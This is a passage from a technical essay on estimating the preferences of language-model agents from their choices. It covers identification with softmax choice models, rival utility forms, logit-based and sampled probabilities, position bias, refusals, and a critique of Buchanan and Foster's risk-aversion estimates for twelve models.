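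Menu 2 works where the ten-dollar divisions failed because it changes the ratio of the agent's gain to its lead. If gain and lead always rise in proportion, they act as one attribute, and the data can determine only one number about it. This happens when the total is fixed, since each dollar the agent keeps beyond an equal split increases its lead by two dollars. Menu 1 has the same ratio, with keeping bringing a gain of four dollars and a lead of eight. On menu 2, keeping brings a gain of six dollars and the same lead of eight.

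With more weights, the researcher needs at least as many independent menus as there are unknown parameters, counting λ. To check independence, the researcher can write the differences between the two options in each menu as a row of numbers. Two menus are independent if neither row is a multiple of the other, as with (4, 8) and (6, 8) in the running example. The ten-dollar divisions fail this check because they have rows such as (3, 6) and (4, 8), which are both multiples of (1, 2). Neither set of menus includes an outcome in which the agent is behind, so the column for envy would contain only zeros and the data could not identify α.

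Passing this check doesn't guarantee useful estimates. If an equal split on menu 2 gave each player $5.90 instead of $4, the rows would still be independent, but the two pairs of values would predict keeping rates of 28.0% and 27.5%, and detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of runs. With the $4 split, the predictions are 12 percentage points apart, so a few hundred runs would be enough.

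It is safer to estimate λ from the same kind of trade-off that the weights describe than from choices where one option is better for everyone. Suppose an agent chooses between ten dollars each and eight dollars each. Neither option involves inequality, so the log-odds of taking the larger amounts are 2/λ, and at λ = 2.01 the agent should take them 73% of the time. A real language model would probably take them nearly every time, so an estimate of λ from such choices would be too small for choices with a real conflict. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models always or almost always chose the option that was better in this way, though the strength of their preference between two assets could shift when a worthless third asset was added to the menu.

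### Comparing rival forms by fit

Identification within one utility function doesn't show that the function is the right one. Suppose the agent feels no guilt at all but is altruistic, with utility own + a × other. As long as the agent is never behind, the guilt form can be rewritten as

own − β × (own − other) = (1 − β) × (own + (β/(1 − β)) × other)

The bracket on the right is the altruistic form with a = β/(1 − β). An agent with β = 0.75 and λ = 2.01 therefore has the same choice probabilities on both menus as an altruist with a = 3 and λ = 8.04, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

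A menu can separate the altruist from an agent motivated by guilt and envy if one option gives the agent less than the other player. For example, the agent might choose between four dollars for each player, and four for itself with ten for the other. The altruist takes the second option 90% of the time. An agent with guilt but no envy is indifferent and takes it half the time, and any envy pushes the rate below half. Before running an experiment, a researcher can simulate rival utility functions in this way and look for menus where the predicted choice rates differ.

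Once the menus include choices that can distinguish the forms, the researcher can fit each form and compare the likelihoods. A form with extra parameters will always fit at least as well as the simpler form it contains, even if the extra parameters only fit noise. Akaike's information criterion corrects for this by, in effect, subtracting one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. The researcher can also compare the forms on choices left out of the fitting.

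Wang and colleagues used held-out choices to compare utility forms on six small open language models. They generated pairs of lotteries with random payoffs and probabilities, some pairs with equal average payoffs and some without, and asked each model to pick one lottery from each pair. The forms they fitted to these choices included linear, power, quadratic, CARA and CRRA functions. They also fitted prospect theory, which treats losses differently from gains, and Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time. The table gives the form that best predicted each model's held-out choices.

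| Language model | Kind of model | Best-fitting form | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-trained only | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pre-trained only | CRRA | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | CRRA | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Specialized in mathematics | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
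| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning model | SAHA (a less common form) | 60.1% |

The instruction-trained models were much more predictable than the rest, and no single form of utility function worked best for all six models. The fitted functions were often not concave, which implies risk-seeking over some range of payoffs. A standard 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance had shown none of this, since all six models scored in its "average" band. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should check that some utility function predicts a model's choices well before interpreting its parameters, and they complain that many earlier studies didn't.

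That is good advice, but the percentage of correct predictions is a crude measure of whether the function is right. If an agent takes the riskier lottery in 70% of runs on every menu, even someone who knew its utility function exactly could predict only 70% of its choices. The 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore mean that every form is wrong, or that the model has ordinary preferences but chooses noisily. Running each menu many times would distinguish these cases, because the researcher could compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

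Held-out likelihood is also a better score than accuracy. Accuracy gives the same credit to a form that assigned the chosen lottery a probability of 0.9 as to one that assigned it 0.51, even though the first made a much stronger prediction. The Epstein–Zin results are also hard to interpret, since part of that form describes the timing of payoffs and these lotteries had no time dimension.

### When beliefs and utilities can stand in for each other

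In these lotteries the agent knows the probabilities, but often an agent doesn't, and its choices then depend on beliefs that the researcher can't see. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure $5 and a bet that pays $12 if a company launches its product this year and nothing if it doesn't. Set the utility of $12 to 1 and of nothing to 0, and let v be the utility of $5. If the agent believes the launch has probability p, the bet's expected utility is p, and its advantage over the sure payment is p − v.

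An agent with p = 0.6 and v = 0.5 is optimistic about the launch and somewhat risk-averse. Another with p = 0.5 and v = 0.4 is less optimistic but also less risk-averse. Because p − v is 0.1 for both, each takes the bet 73% of the time when λ = 0.1, so we can't tell them apart using this menu, however much data we collect.

A bet with a known probability does. If the $12 depends on a fair coin, the first agent takes the bet 50% of the time and the second 73%. When λ is unknown as well, a further bet with a different stated probability provides the missing equation. The researcher can then return to the product launch and solve for p. (The researcher can also ask the agent for its probabilities, as some have done with medical diagnoses, but then has to trust the answers.)

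Jeff Helzner works out the general case in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. In his model, each option has a list of numerical features, and the agent's beliefs about the option's possible consequences are determined by those features and a set of weights on them. The worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, which fixes the level and scale of the utility function. The unknowns are the belief weights, the utilities of the other consequences and the precision 1/λ.

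The precision is identifiable if the expected utilities are known and differ between options on at least one menu. Usually they are not known, and the choices identify only the precision multiplied by the gaps between expected utilities. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities solves this in principle. Helzner proves that choices among such lotteries determine both the precision and all the utilities, provided there are at least as many lotteries as consequences, the lotteries are varied enough, and the menus overlap enough to connect them.

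Even then, the beliefs are identifiable only if the data supply at least as many independent differences in expected utility as there are free belief weights. With R distinct options, the data can supply at most R − 1 such differences. The number of free belief weights is the number of features times one less than the number of consequences. Helzner's simulations had 10 belief weights and up to 14 differences, and a numerical check confirmed that the differences were enough. His experiments with language models had 64 or 96 belief weights and only 29 differences, so collecting more choices on the same options could not have identified the beliefs.

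Helzner also found little benefit from stated-probability lotteries in a simulation with a realistic amount of data. He simulated 100 agents and compared estimates based on 50 choices with unknown probabilities to estimates based on 25 of those choices plus 25 choices among stated lotteries. With the stated lotteries, the intervals around the utilities were only 0.8% narrower, the errors were no smaller, and the estimates of the precision did not detectably improve. By contrast, going from 25 to 50 choices with unknown probabilities reduced the error in the estimated precision by about 27%. These comparisons assume that the agent is equally precise with stated and unstated probabilities.

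The gain was probably negligible largely because the simulated agents were so noisy. Their median precision was 1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. An agent with that precision chooses the best consequence over the worst only 73% of the time, even when both are certain, so twenty-five of its choices provide little information about subtler preferences. The language models were far more precise, with central estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 53 and 85, so stated lotteries might be much more informative about them.

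To estimate the utilities better, Helzner suggests offering the agent a choice between an intermediate consequence for certain and an even chance of the best and worst consequences. The gamble has a utility of 0.5, so the log-odds of choosing the certain consequence depend directly on how far its utility is from 0.5. At a precision of 1, though, raising that utility from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the choice probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%. He therefore expects researchers to need larger samples or stronger prior assumptions as well. A precise agent presents the opposite problem, because it will choose the same option almost every time unless the gamble is close to its point of indifference. Researchers could find that point by gradually changing the odds across a series of gambles.

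Helzner's experiments show that a researcher can still detect changes in a model's precision when its beliefs are unidentifiable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several gambles on urns to accept. Helzner varied the sampling temperature and collected 300 choices at each of five settings. GPT-4o's estimated precision fell in both tasks as the temperature rose. He detected no such decline for Claude, but in the insurance task the experiment could not have reliably detected a decline as steep as GPT-4o's.

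The urn task shows the limits of this approach. People often avoid bets whose odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If a model avoided the ambiguous urns for this reason, its avoidance would look like pessimistic beliefs about them in Helzner's framework, and any avoidance that pessimism couldn't reproduce would look like noise. Helzner points out that his data can't separate ambiguity aversion, pessimistic beliefs and noise.

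### When higher risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Other menus fail because two values of a single parameter predict the same choice probability. The earlier choice between a sure five dollars and an even chance of twelve was one such menu for CARA utility. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015), the working paper behind their 2018 article, shows that this problem affects every pair of options that differ in riskiness, for both CARA and CRRA expected utility and for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. Beyond some level of risk aversion, the model predicts that a more risk-averse agent will choose the riskier option more often.

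In the example, an agent chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A CRRA agent is indifferent at γ = 0.19 and prefers the sure payment at every higher γ. The table applies the softmax rule with λ = 1, first to expected utilities and then to certainty equivalents in dollars.

| Risk aversion γ | Utility advantage of the sure $5 | Gamble chosen, softmax on utility | Dollar advantage of the sure $5 | Gamble chosen, softmax on dollars |
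|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% | −$1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% | $2.20 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% | $3.07 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% | $3.89 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% | $3.97 | 2% |

The second and third columns show that as γ rises above 0.75, the utility advantage of the sure payment shrinks and the predicted share of gambles rises towards one half. At γ = 2 the utility of x dollars is −1/x, so $1 has utility −1 and $5 has utility −0.2. At γ = 5 the utility is −1/(4x⁴), and the same amounts have utilities −0.25 and −0.0004. All the utilities shrink towards zero while λ stays at 1. In dollars, though, the advantage of the sure payment keeps growing.

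This causes two problems for estimation. First, an agent that takes the gamble a third of the time could have a γ of either 2 or about 0.32. Second, the predicted share of gambles is at least 22% for every γ, so an agent that never gambles gets an estimate of 0.75, however cautious it is. As the payoffs grow, the turning point moves down towards the point of indifference, which is 0.19 here. Apesteguia and Ballester find the same pattern for impatience in choices between earlier and later payments, although there it usually appears only at implausibly high levels of impatience.

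The bias also affects estimates from real data. Fitted to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, the standard model gave a risk aversion of 0.66, while a model without the bias gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

### Remedies and a partial defense

The model that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend puts the noise on the preference parameter instead of on the utilities. In each decision the agent draws a value of γ around its usual one and takes the option that is best for that value. In the example it gambles whenever the draw falls below 0.19, which becomes steadily less likely as its usual γ rises. The drawback is that if one option is better than another at every value of γ, the model gives the worse option a probability of zero. A single choice of a dominated option makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero, which is a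 serious risk with thousands of answers from a language model.

Another solution is to choose a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does for portfolios. If utility is the expected return minus ρ times a measure of risk, a higher ρ always lowers the riskier portfolio's utility relative to the safer one's. But such functions can also imply odd preferences. If the measure of risk is the variance, an agent with ρ = 0.02 values the gamble from the example at about 0.63, so it prefers a sure $1 even though the gamble never pays less than $1.

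Keeping CRRA utility and estimating λ together with γ solves part of the problem. Conte and Hey (2026) point out in *REDRUM* that if all utility gaps shrink by the same factor, a smaller λ compensates exactly. But a single λ can't compensate when the gaps shrink by different factors. Multiplying every payoff in the example by ten makes the utility gap 10 times smaller at γ = 2 but 10,000 times smaller at γ = 5, so no single λ suits both the original menu and the larger one. Conte and Hey recommend allowing a few noise scales for different groups of tasks, and their simulations suggest that this restores stable estimates.

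In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept the criticism of the standard model but think Apesteguia and Ballester ask too much of its replacements. They describe two lotteries with the same worst outcome, 4. In the better case, the safer lottery gives 10, while the riskier one gives 9 or 12 with equal probability. A moderately cautious agent prefers the safer lottery. An extremely cautious agent considers almost only the worst outcome, so it is nearly indifferent between the two. Its choices should therefore be close to even, and predicting this is not a flaw in a model.

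One proposal is to measure the strength of a preference by a premium, the amount of money that must be added to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. A model then needs to predict more cautious choices from more risk-averse agents only where this premium rises with risk aversion. This condition holds for every choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and for most of the pairs of lotteries that experimenters use.

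Softmax on expected utility fails even this weaker test. Models with noise on the premiums or on the risk parameter pass. Softmax on certainty equivalents (the last column of the table) passes for CARA utility. For CRRA utility, it passes when one option is a sure amount but can fail when both are risky. Keffert and Schweizer found that it failed for 36 of the 40 lottery pairs in a standard set, including a choice between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000.

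The premium model seems the better default for AI agents. Unlike the model with noise on γ, it allows for occasional bad choices, and researchers can estimate it by ordinary maximum likelihood. The premium is also in dollars, so λ keeps the same units at every level of risk aversion. A researcher who prefers the standard model should at least estimate a separate λ for each agent. When Keffert and Schweizer estimated γ for each person in the same experiment but used one λ for everyone, the estimates fell in a narrow range. When they gave each person a separate λ, most of the estimates became similar to those of the other models.

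## Measuring the agent's action probabilities

To fit any of these models, a researcher can estimate the agent's action probabilities by counting its choices over many runs of each menu, which works for any agent. If the agent is a language model, the researcher can instead get the probabilities from the scores the model computes before it answers. This method is exact and takes little compute, but it only suits agents that answer without reasoning first, and many companies don't give customers access to the scores.

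### Counting sampled actions

If an agent takes an action with probability p, the fraction of n independent runs in which it does so has a standard error of

√(p(1−p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every result from a language-model test. For the agent that kept eight dollars in 27 of 100 runs, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 36%. If λ is two dollars, the guilt weight could be from 0.70 to 1.00. Halving the 95% interval would take 400 runs.

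The formula is unreliable when an action is rare. If the agent never keeps the eight dollars in 20 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an agent that keeps them 10% of the time would produce the same result in about one in eight experiments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. The likelihood uses the counts themselves, so a zero on one menu is not a problem if other menus give more varied results.

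Repeating one menu soon stops helping. Miller shows this for test questions, and his calculation carries over to menus. Suppose a researcher wants the agent's average rate of keeping the larger share across some large class of menus, and the rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 on each of them. With N menus and K runs on each, the variance of the estimated average is

(1/12 + 1/(6K))/N

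Running each menu more times shrinks only the second term. A total of 2,000 runs gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points when split into 20 menus of 100 runs each, 3.0 points with 100 menus of 20 runs, and 1.1 points with 2,000 menus of one run.

Adding menus also tends to improve estimates of preference parameters more than repeating the same menus does. Every menu has quirks that the utility function leaves out, such as a round number or an awkward phrase. These quirks tend to average out across many menus, but by repeating one menu the researcher only measures its quirks more precisely. Some repetition is still useful because it lets the researcher check whether the fitted probability on a menu matches the observed frequency.

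Runs are most informative on menus where the agent is close to indifferent. The information in one run is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the agent chooses a given option, so about 13 runs on a menu where it chooses one option 98% of the time give as much information as one run where it is indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, therefore recommends a broad first round of menus followed by a second round close to the estimated point of indifference. Buchanan and Foster didn't do this, because they wanted every model to face the same menus.

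### Reading probabilities from token logits

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the *token logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Its probability of writing a given token is proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. If the agent has to answer with the letter A or B and τ is 1, the logit of A minus the logit of B is the log-odds that it chooses A.

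A single reading of the logits gives an action's probability exactly, whereas estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 samples. Miller points out that using the logits removes the sampling noise and leaves only the variation between menus.

Anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model because its parameters are public. Access to token probabilities from closed models is inconsistent. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message they got when requesting token probabilities from reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1.

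Even when the logits are available, the first token may not be the answer, because a chat model can open with a courtesy or a disclaimer and name its choice later. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions in a standard knowledge test. Larger models tended to have fewer mismatches. Buchanan and Foster reduce the problem by starting an open model's reply with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be the letter.

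### Agents that reason before they act

An agent that writes out its reasoning first may reach different conclusions in different runs. Its action probability is a sum over all the reasoning texts r that it could write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

Suppose that in three quarters of its runs the agent reasons about fairness and then keeps the eight dollars with probability 0.03. In the other quarter, it reasons about profit and keeps the money with probability 0.99. Its overall probability of keeping the money is 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.27. A researcher who reads the logits after only one reasoning text will find either 0.03 or 0.99, and neither is a useful estimate of the overall probability.

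Nobody can list every possible reasoning text, so the researcher has to sample them. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues for this reason that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to interpret a reasoning model. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) cut reasoning texts off after each sentence and had the model finish them many times. When the outcome was uncertain at the start, sentences that weighed the alternatives often changed the probabilities substantially. Resampling takes so much compute that the paper looks for ways to predict the probabilities without it.

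With an open-weight model, the researcher can sample the reasoning, read P(a | r) at the end of each text and average these probabilities instead of counting final answers. This removes the randomness of sampling the final answer, so the estimate needs fewer samples. It would hardly help in the example, because the reasoning almost determines the choice.

### Temperature

For an agent that answers with a single token, changing the temperature τ only rescales λ. Dividing every logit by τ divides the log-odds by τ, so halving the temperature halves λ and does not change the preference parameters.

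This no longer holds once the agent can express the same action in several ways. Suppose it answers in words, starting with "Keep" 40% of the time and with "Split" or "Half" 30% of the time each, so that it splits the money evenly in 60% of runs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which reduces the probability of an even split to 53%. Halving λ would have raised it to 69%. At a temperature of 0.25 the agent keeps the money 61% of the time, and near zero it almost always does, so its preference appears to have reversed.

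Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, for answers of several tokens, lowering the temperature at each token is not equivalent to raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. A smaller λ would do the latter if each whole answer were an option. Lowering the temperature at each token doesn't take into account whether an opening leads to one very probable continuation or to many improbable ones. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers with an uncertain continuation have a probability of 0.308 when a temperature of 0.5 is applied at each token, but 0.213 when the sharpening is applied to whole answers. Researchers therefore can't convert an estimate for a reasoning agent from one temperature to another by adjusting λ.

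Some experimenters set the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers. Miller advises against it. In one of his examples it triples the variance between questions, because every probability jumps to 0 or 1. For estimating utility this is a serious loss, since a model that favors an option by 51 to 49 then looks the same as one that favors it by 99 to 1. The usual choice is a temperature of 1, with top-p also at 1. (Top-p is a setting that discards the least probable tokens, which would make rare actions impossible.)

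Increasingly, researchers can't set the temperature themselves. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tried to set GPT-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error. According to the error message, the model accepts only 1.

### Order, wording and earlier answers

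Many language models favor whichever option comes first. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Llama 3.2 3B picked the first option every time, so its answers contained no information about its preferences. Llama 3.3 70B showed a weaker bias, and GPT-4o showed little or none.

When the agent's bias toward the first option is moderate, the researcher can remove it by presenting each menu in both orders. Let d be the log-odds of choosing option X over option Y without the bias, and let b be the amount the bias adds to the log-odds of choosing the first option. Those log-odds are d + b when X comes first and −d + b when Y does, so d is half the difference between them.

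Position bias has to be subtracted in log-odds. Suppose the agent's preference for X is d = 1 and its bias toward the first option is b = 3, both in log-odds. The agent then chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when X comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2, so shuffling the options and pooling the answers underestimates the preference by a factor of five. Adding a position term to the choice model avoids this.

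The bias may come from an option's label rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews earlier findings that preferences for particular labels, such as the letter A, matter more than preferences for particular places in the list. It concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a company's service returns only text. Swapping the options while keeping the letters in place corrects for both biases.

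Ten options have more than three million possible orders. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten answers each and used a Latin square, a set of ten orders in which every option occupies every position once. This balances position bias across the options but doesn't eliminate it. When models picked the answer representing Confucian Asia, that answer was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without position bias.

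Small changes in wording can also affect the results. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", rather than which it prefers, may strengthen its tendency to pick the item that comes earlier in the alphabet. It is therefore sensible to repeat the whole experiment with several wordings and include the spread between the resulting estimates in the uncertainty.

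Each decision also needs a fresh conversation, because the likelihood treats runs as independent, and an agent that can see its earlier answers may repeat them or try to balance them out. Asking for 100 decisions in one reply is no better. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models are poor at producing random draws on request. When Qwen3 had to pick uniformly from 1 to 100 without reasoning, it answered 42 every time.

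### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies will name no option on the menu. Suppose an agent keeps the eight dollars in 20 of 100 runs, splits evenly in 60 and refuses to choose in 20. Dropping the refusals puts the rate of keeping the money at 25%. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which had models choose between safe payments and lotteries, counted replies that expressed no preference as half a choice for each option. That method would give 30% here. If the agent refuses only when it was about to keep the money, the correct rate is 40%.

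Counting each refusal as half a choice of each option pulls the estimate towards indifference, which is reasonable for "I have no preference" but hard to defend for "I can't give financial advice". Dropping refusals does not distort the estimate if the agent's chance of refusing doesn't depend on which option it was leaning towards. A third approach treats refusal as an action with its own utility, which assumes that the softmax rule applies to refusal too. Whichever approach the researcher takes, the results should include the number of invalid answers on each menu, because a refusal rate that rises with the stakes is also a finding about the agent.

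### Buchanan and Foster: token sampling as a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) used both kinds of data to estimate the risk aversion of twelve language models. They start from the proposition that sampling at temperature τ is exactly equivalent to adding τ times an independent Gumbel draw to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The proof uses the integral that gave the softmax rule, with logits in place of utilities and τ in place of λ.

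The proposition is correct, but it is a property of softmax and doesn't involve preferences. It also holds for a model with random parameters, or for a model choosing the next word of a recipe. To infer preferences from logits, Buchanan and Foster also assume that the logit of an option's label equals the option's utility times a constant, plus a number that is the same for every token in that prompt. The constant must be the same in every prompt.

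Whether one stable utility lies behind the logits is an empirical question, and much of the paper tests it. A logit for the letter A may include a bonus for the letter, for coming first or for some phrase in the prompt, and the softmax rule would still hold. The paper's conclusion therefore goes too far in stating that the link between logits and utility follows from the softmax rule and needs no auxiliary assumption.

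### Estimating risk aversion from portfolio choices

In the experiment, a model chooses one of two annual portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent. Buchanan and Foster assume the utility

V = μ − ρ(σ² + μ²)

This is the expected value of x − ρx² for an uncertain return x, since the average of x² is σ² + μ². A model with ρ = 0 cares only about the expected return, and a larger ρ means more risk aversion. (The values look tiny because squared percentages are large numbers.)

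For example, one portfolio might have a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier one returns 6 points more, and its σ² + μ² is 1,132 higher, so a model should prefer it if ρ is below 6/1,132, or about 0.0053.

For the open-weight models, they recorded the logits of A and B on 680 menus, presented each menu in both orders, and took half the difference as described above. They then fitted the regression

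logit gap = (1/λ) × Δμ − (ρ/λ) × Δ(σ² + μ²)

where Δ is the difference between the two portfolios. Dividing the second coefficient by the first and changing the sign gives ρ. They chose menus in which return and risk differed widely and didn't move together, so that the regression could separate the coefficients. A given prompt always produces the same logits, so the scatter around the fitted line comes from flaws in the utility function or the scaling assumption and not from sampling.

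For the closed models, they counted choices on 400 menus in both orders, with 20 runs of each, or about 16,000 runs per model. If the model chose A in Y of the n valid runs on a menu, that menu contributes

Y × log p + (n − Y) × log(1 − p)

to the logarithm of the likelihood. Here p is the softmax probability of A for given values of ρ and λ, with an added term for the advantage of being option A. The estimates are the values that make the sum over all menus as large as possible.

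The table gives the estimates and the scores from four of six consistency tests. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. "On menu" is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. "Identical options" is twice the probability share of the less favored label when A and B are the same portfolio. "Transitivity" is the proportion of cases in which a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. "Added option" measures how little the odds between two portfolios change when a third portfolio, worse than both, is added.

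| Model | On menu | Identical options | Transitivity | Added option | Precision 1/λ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.0033 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.0031 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.0045 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.0114 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.0079 |
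| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.0091 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.0048 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

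The fitted utility function is risk-averse for every model, and ρ varies by a factor of nearly four across models. On the example menu, the fitted values imply that Qwen 3 14B chooses the riskier portfolio 81% of the time and Ministral 34%.

The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variance in the open models' logit gaps. These menus contained unusually large differences, which makes the high figures weaker support for the utility function. On random menus from the same range of portfolios, the formula explained only 48% to 71%. The estimates of ρ barely changed, but those of the precision rose by 7% to 47%. So the logit gap seems to grow less than proportionally with the utility gap, contrary to the assumption that the precision is the same for all prompts.

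### Where the models are inconsistent

All twelve models scored perfectly on the two tests missing from the table, monotonicity and continuity. In the monotonicity test, they gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. In the continuity test, one portfolio changed step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and the models' preferences passed through indifference along the way.

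When the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always chose the same label. This bias also affected choices between different portfolios. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, the seven open models kept the same label after the portfolios swapped places in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utility function rated as equal, but never when one portfolio was clearly better. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly alike, where they consider it harmless because the outcome is the same either way. Position therefore decides many of the choices near indifference, where a sampled choice carries the most information.

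The softmax rule's independence property implies that adding an inferior third portfolio should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which means those odds shifted by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a shift of about 18%. These scores shouldn't be used to rank models by how stable their preferences are, because both this score and the one for identical options depend on the model's precision, λ. A model with low precision has small log-odds everywhere, so they can't shift by much. Dividing each shift in log-odds by the model's precision gives a rough equivalent in expected return, which is 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, so Llama's shift is larger by this measure.

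The estimates also depend on the wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models, once with the options laid out in a compact table and once with a few phrases swapped for neutral synonyms, such as "comparing two portfolios" for "have two options". They also let four of the models reason before answering.

| Model | ρ, original wording | ρ, compact table | ρ, neutral synonyms | ρ, with reasoning |
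|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | |

Ministral is the most risk-averse of the seven open models in the original wording but only fourth in each of the other two. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral when the same numbers appear in a table. For these two models, the original estimate describes a response to one prompt more than a general attitude to risk. The estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B change much less with the wording. The published standard errors don't include this variation because they are calculated for a fixed wording.

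Reasoning made all four models' choices more precise, but it raised ρ in two models and lowered it in the other two. It also strengthened the position bias in all four and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B. An estimate from single-token answers therefore poorly predicts how the same model will choose after reasoning.

### Fine-tuning a model to a preset risk aversion

The value of ρ in an ordinary model is unknown, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. Buchanan and Foster therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a ρ they chose in advance. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that the utility function implies and trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to this target. The training also penalized label bias, changes in the odds when an inferior option appears, and answers outside the menu. They then estimated ρ from menus the model had not seen in training.

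| Target ρ | Estimated ρ | Standard error | Identical options | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

By the paper's own figures, the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets, so both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper reports that they lie inside. The errors are trivial in practice. An error of 0.00006 in ρ changes the utility gap on the example menu by 0.07 percentage points of return.

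An earlier version of the training, without most of the penalties for inconsistency, also matched the targets closely, but its scores for the added option were only 0.355 and 0.587. A model can have the intended ρ on two-option menus and still change its relative preferences when a third option appears, so recovering ρ accurately is not evidence of consistency.

The exercise shows that the estimator works when the assumed utility function is right. It gives less support to the estimates for ordinary models, because the training pushed the logit gaps towards the formula that the estimator fitted. It also doesn't show whether the new attitude to risk would carry over to decisions that don't involve portfolios.

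## Maximizing the likelihood: the calculation and a worked example

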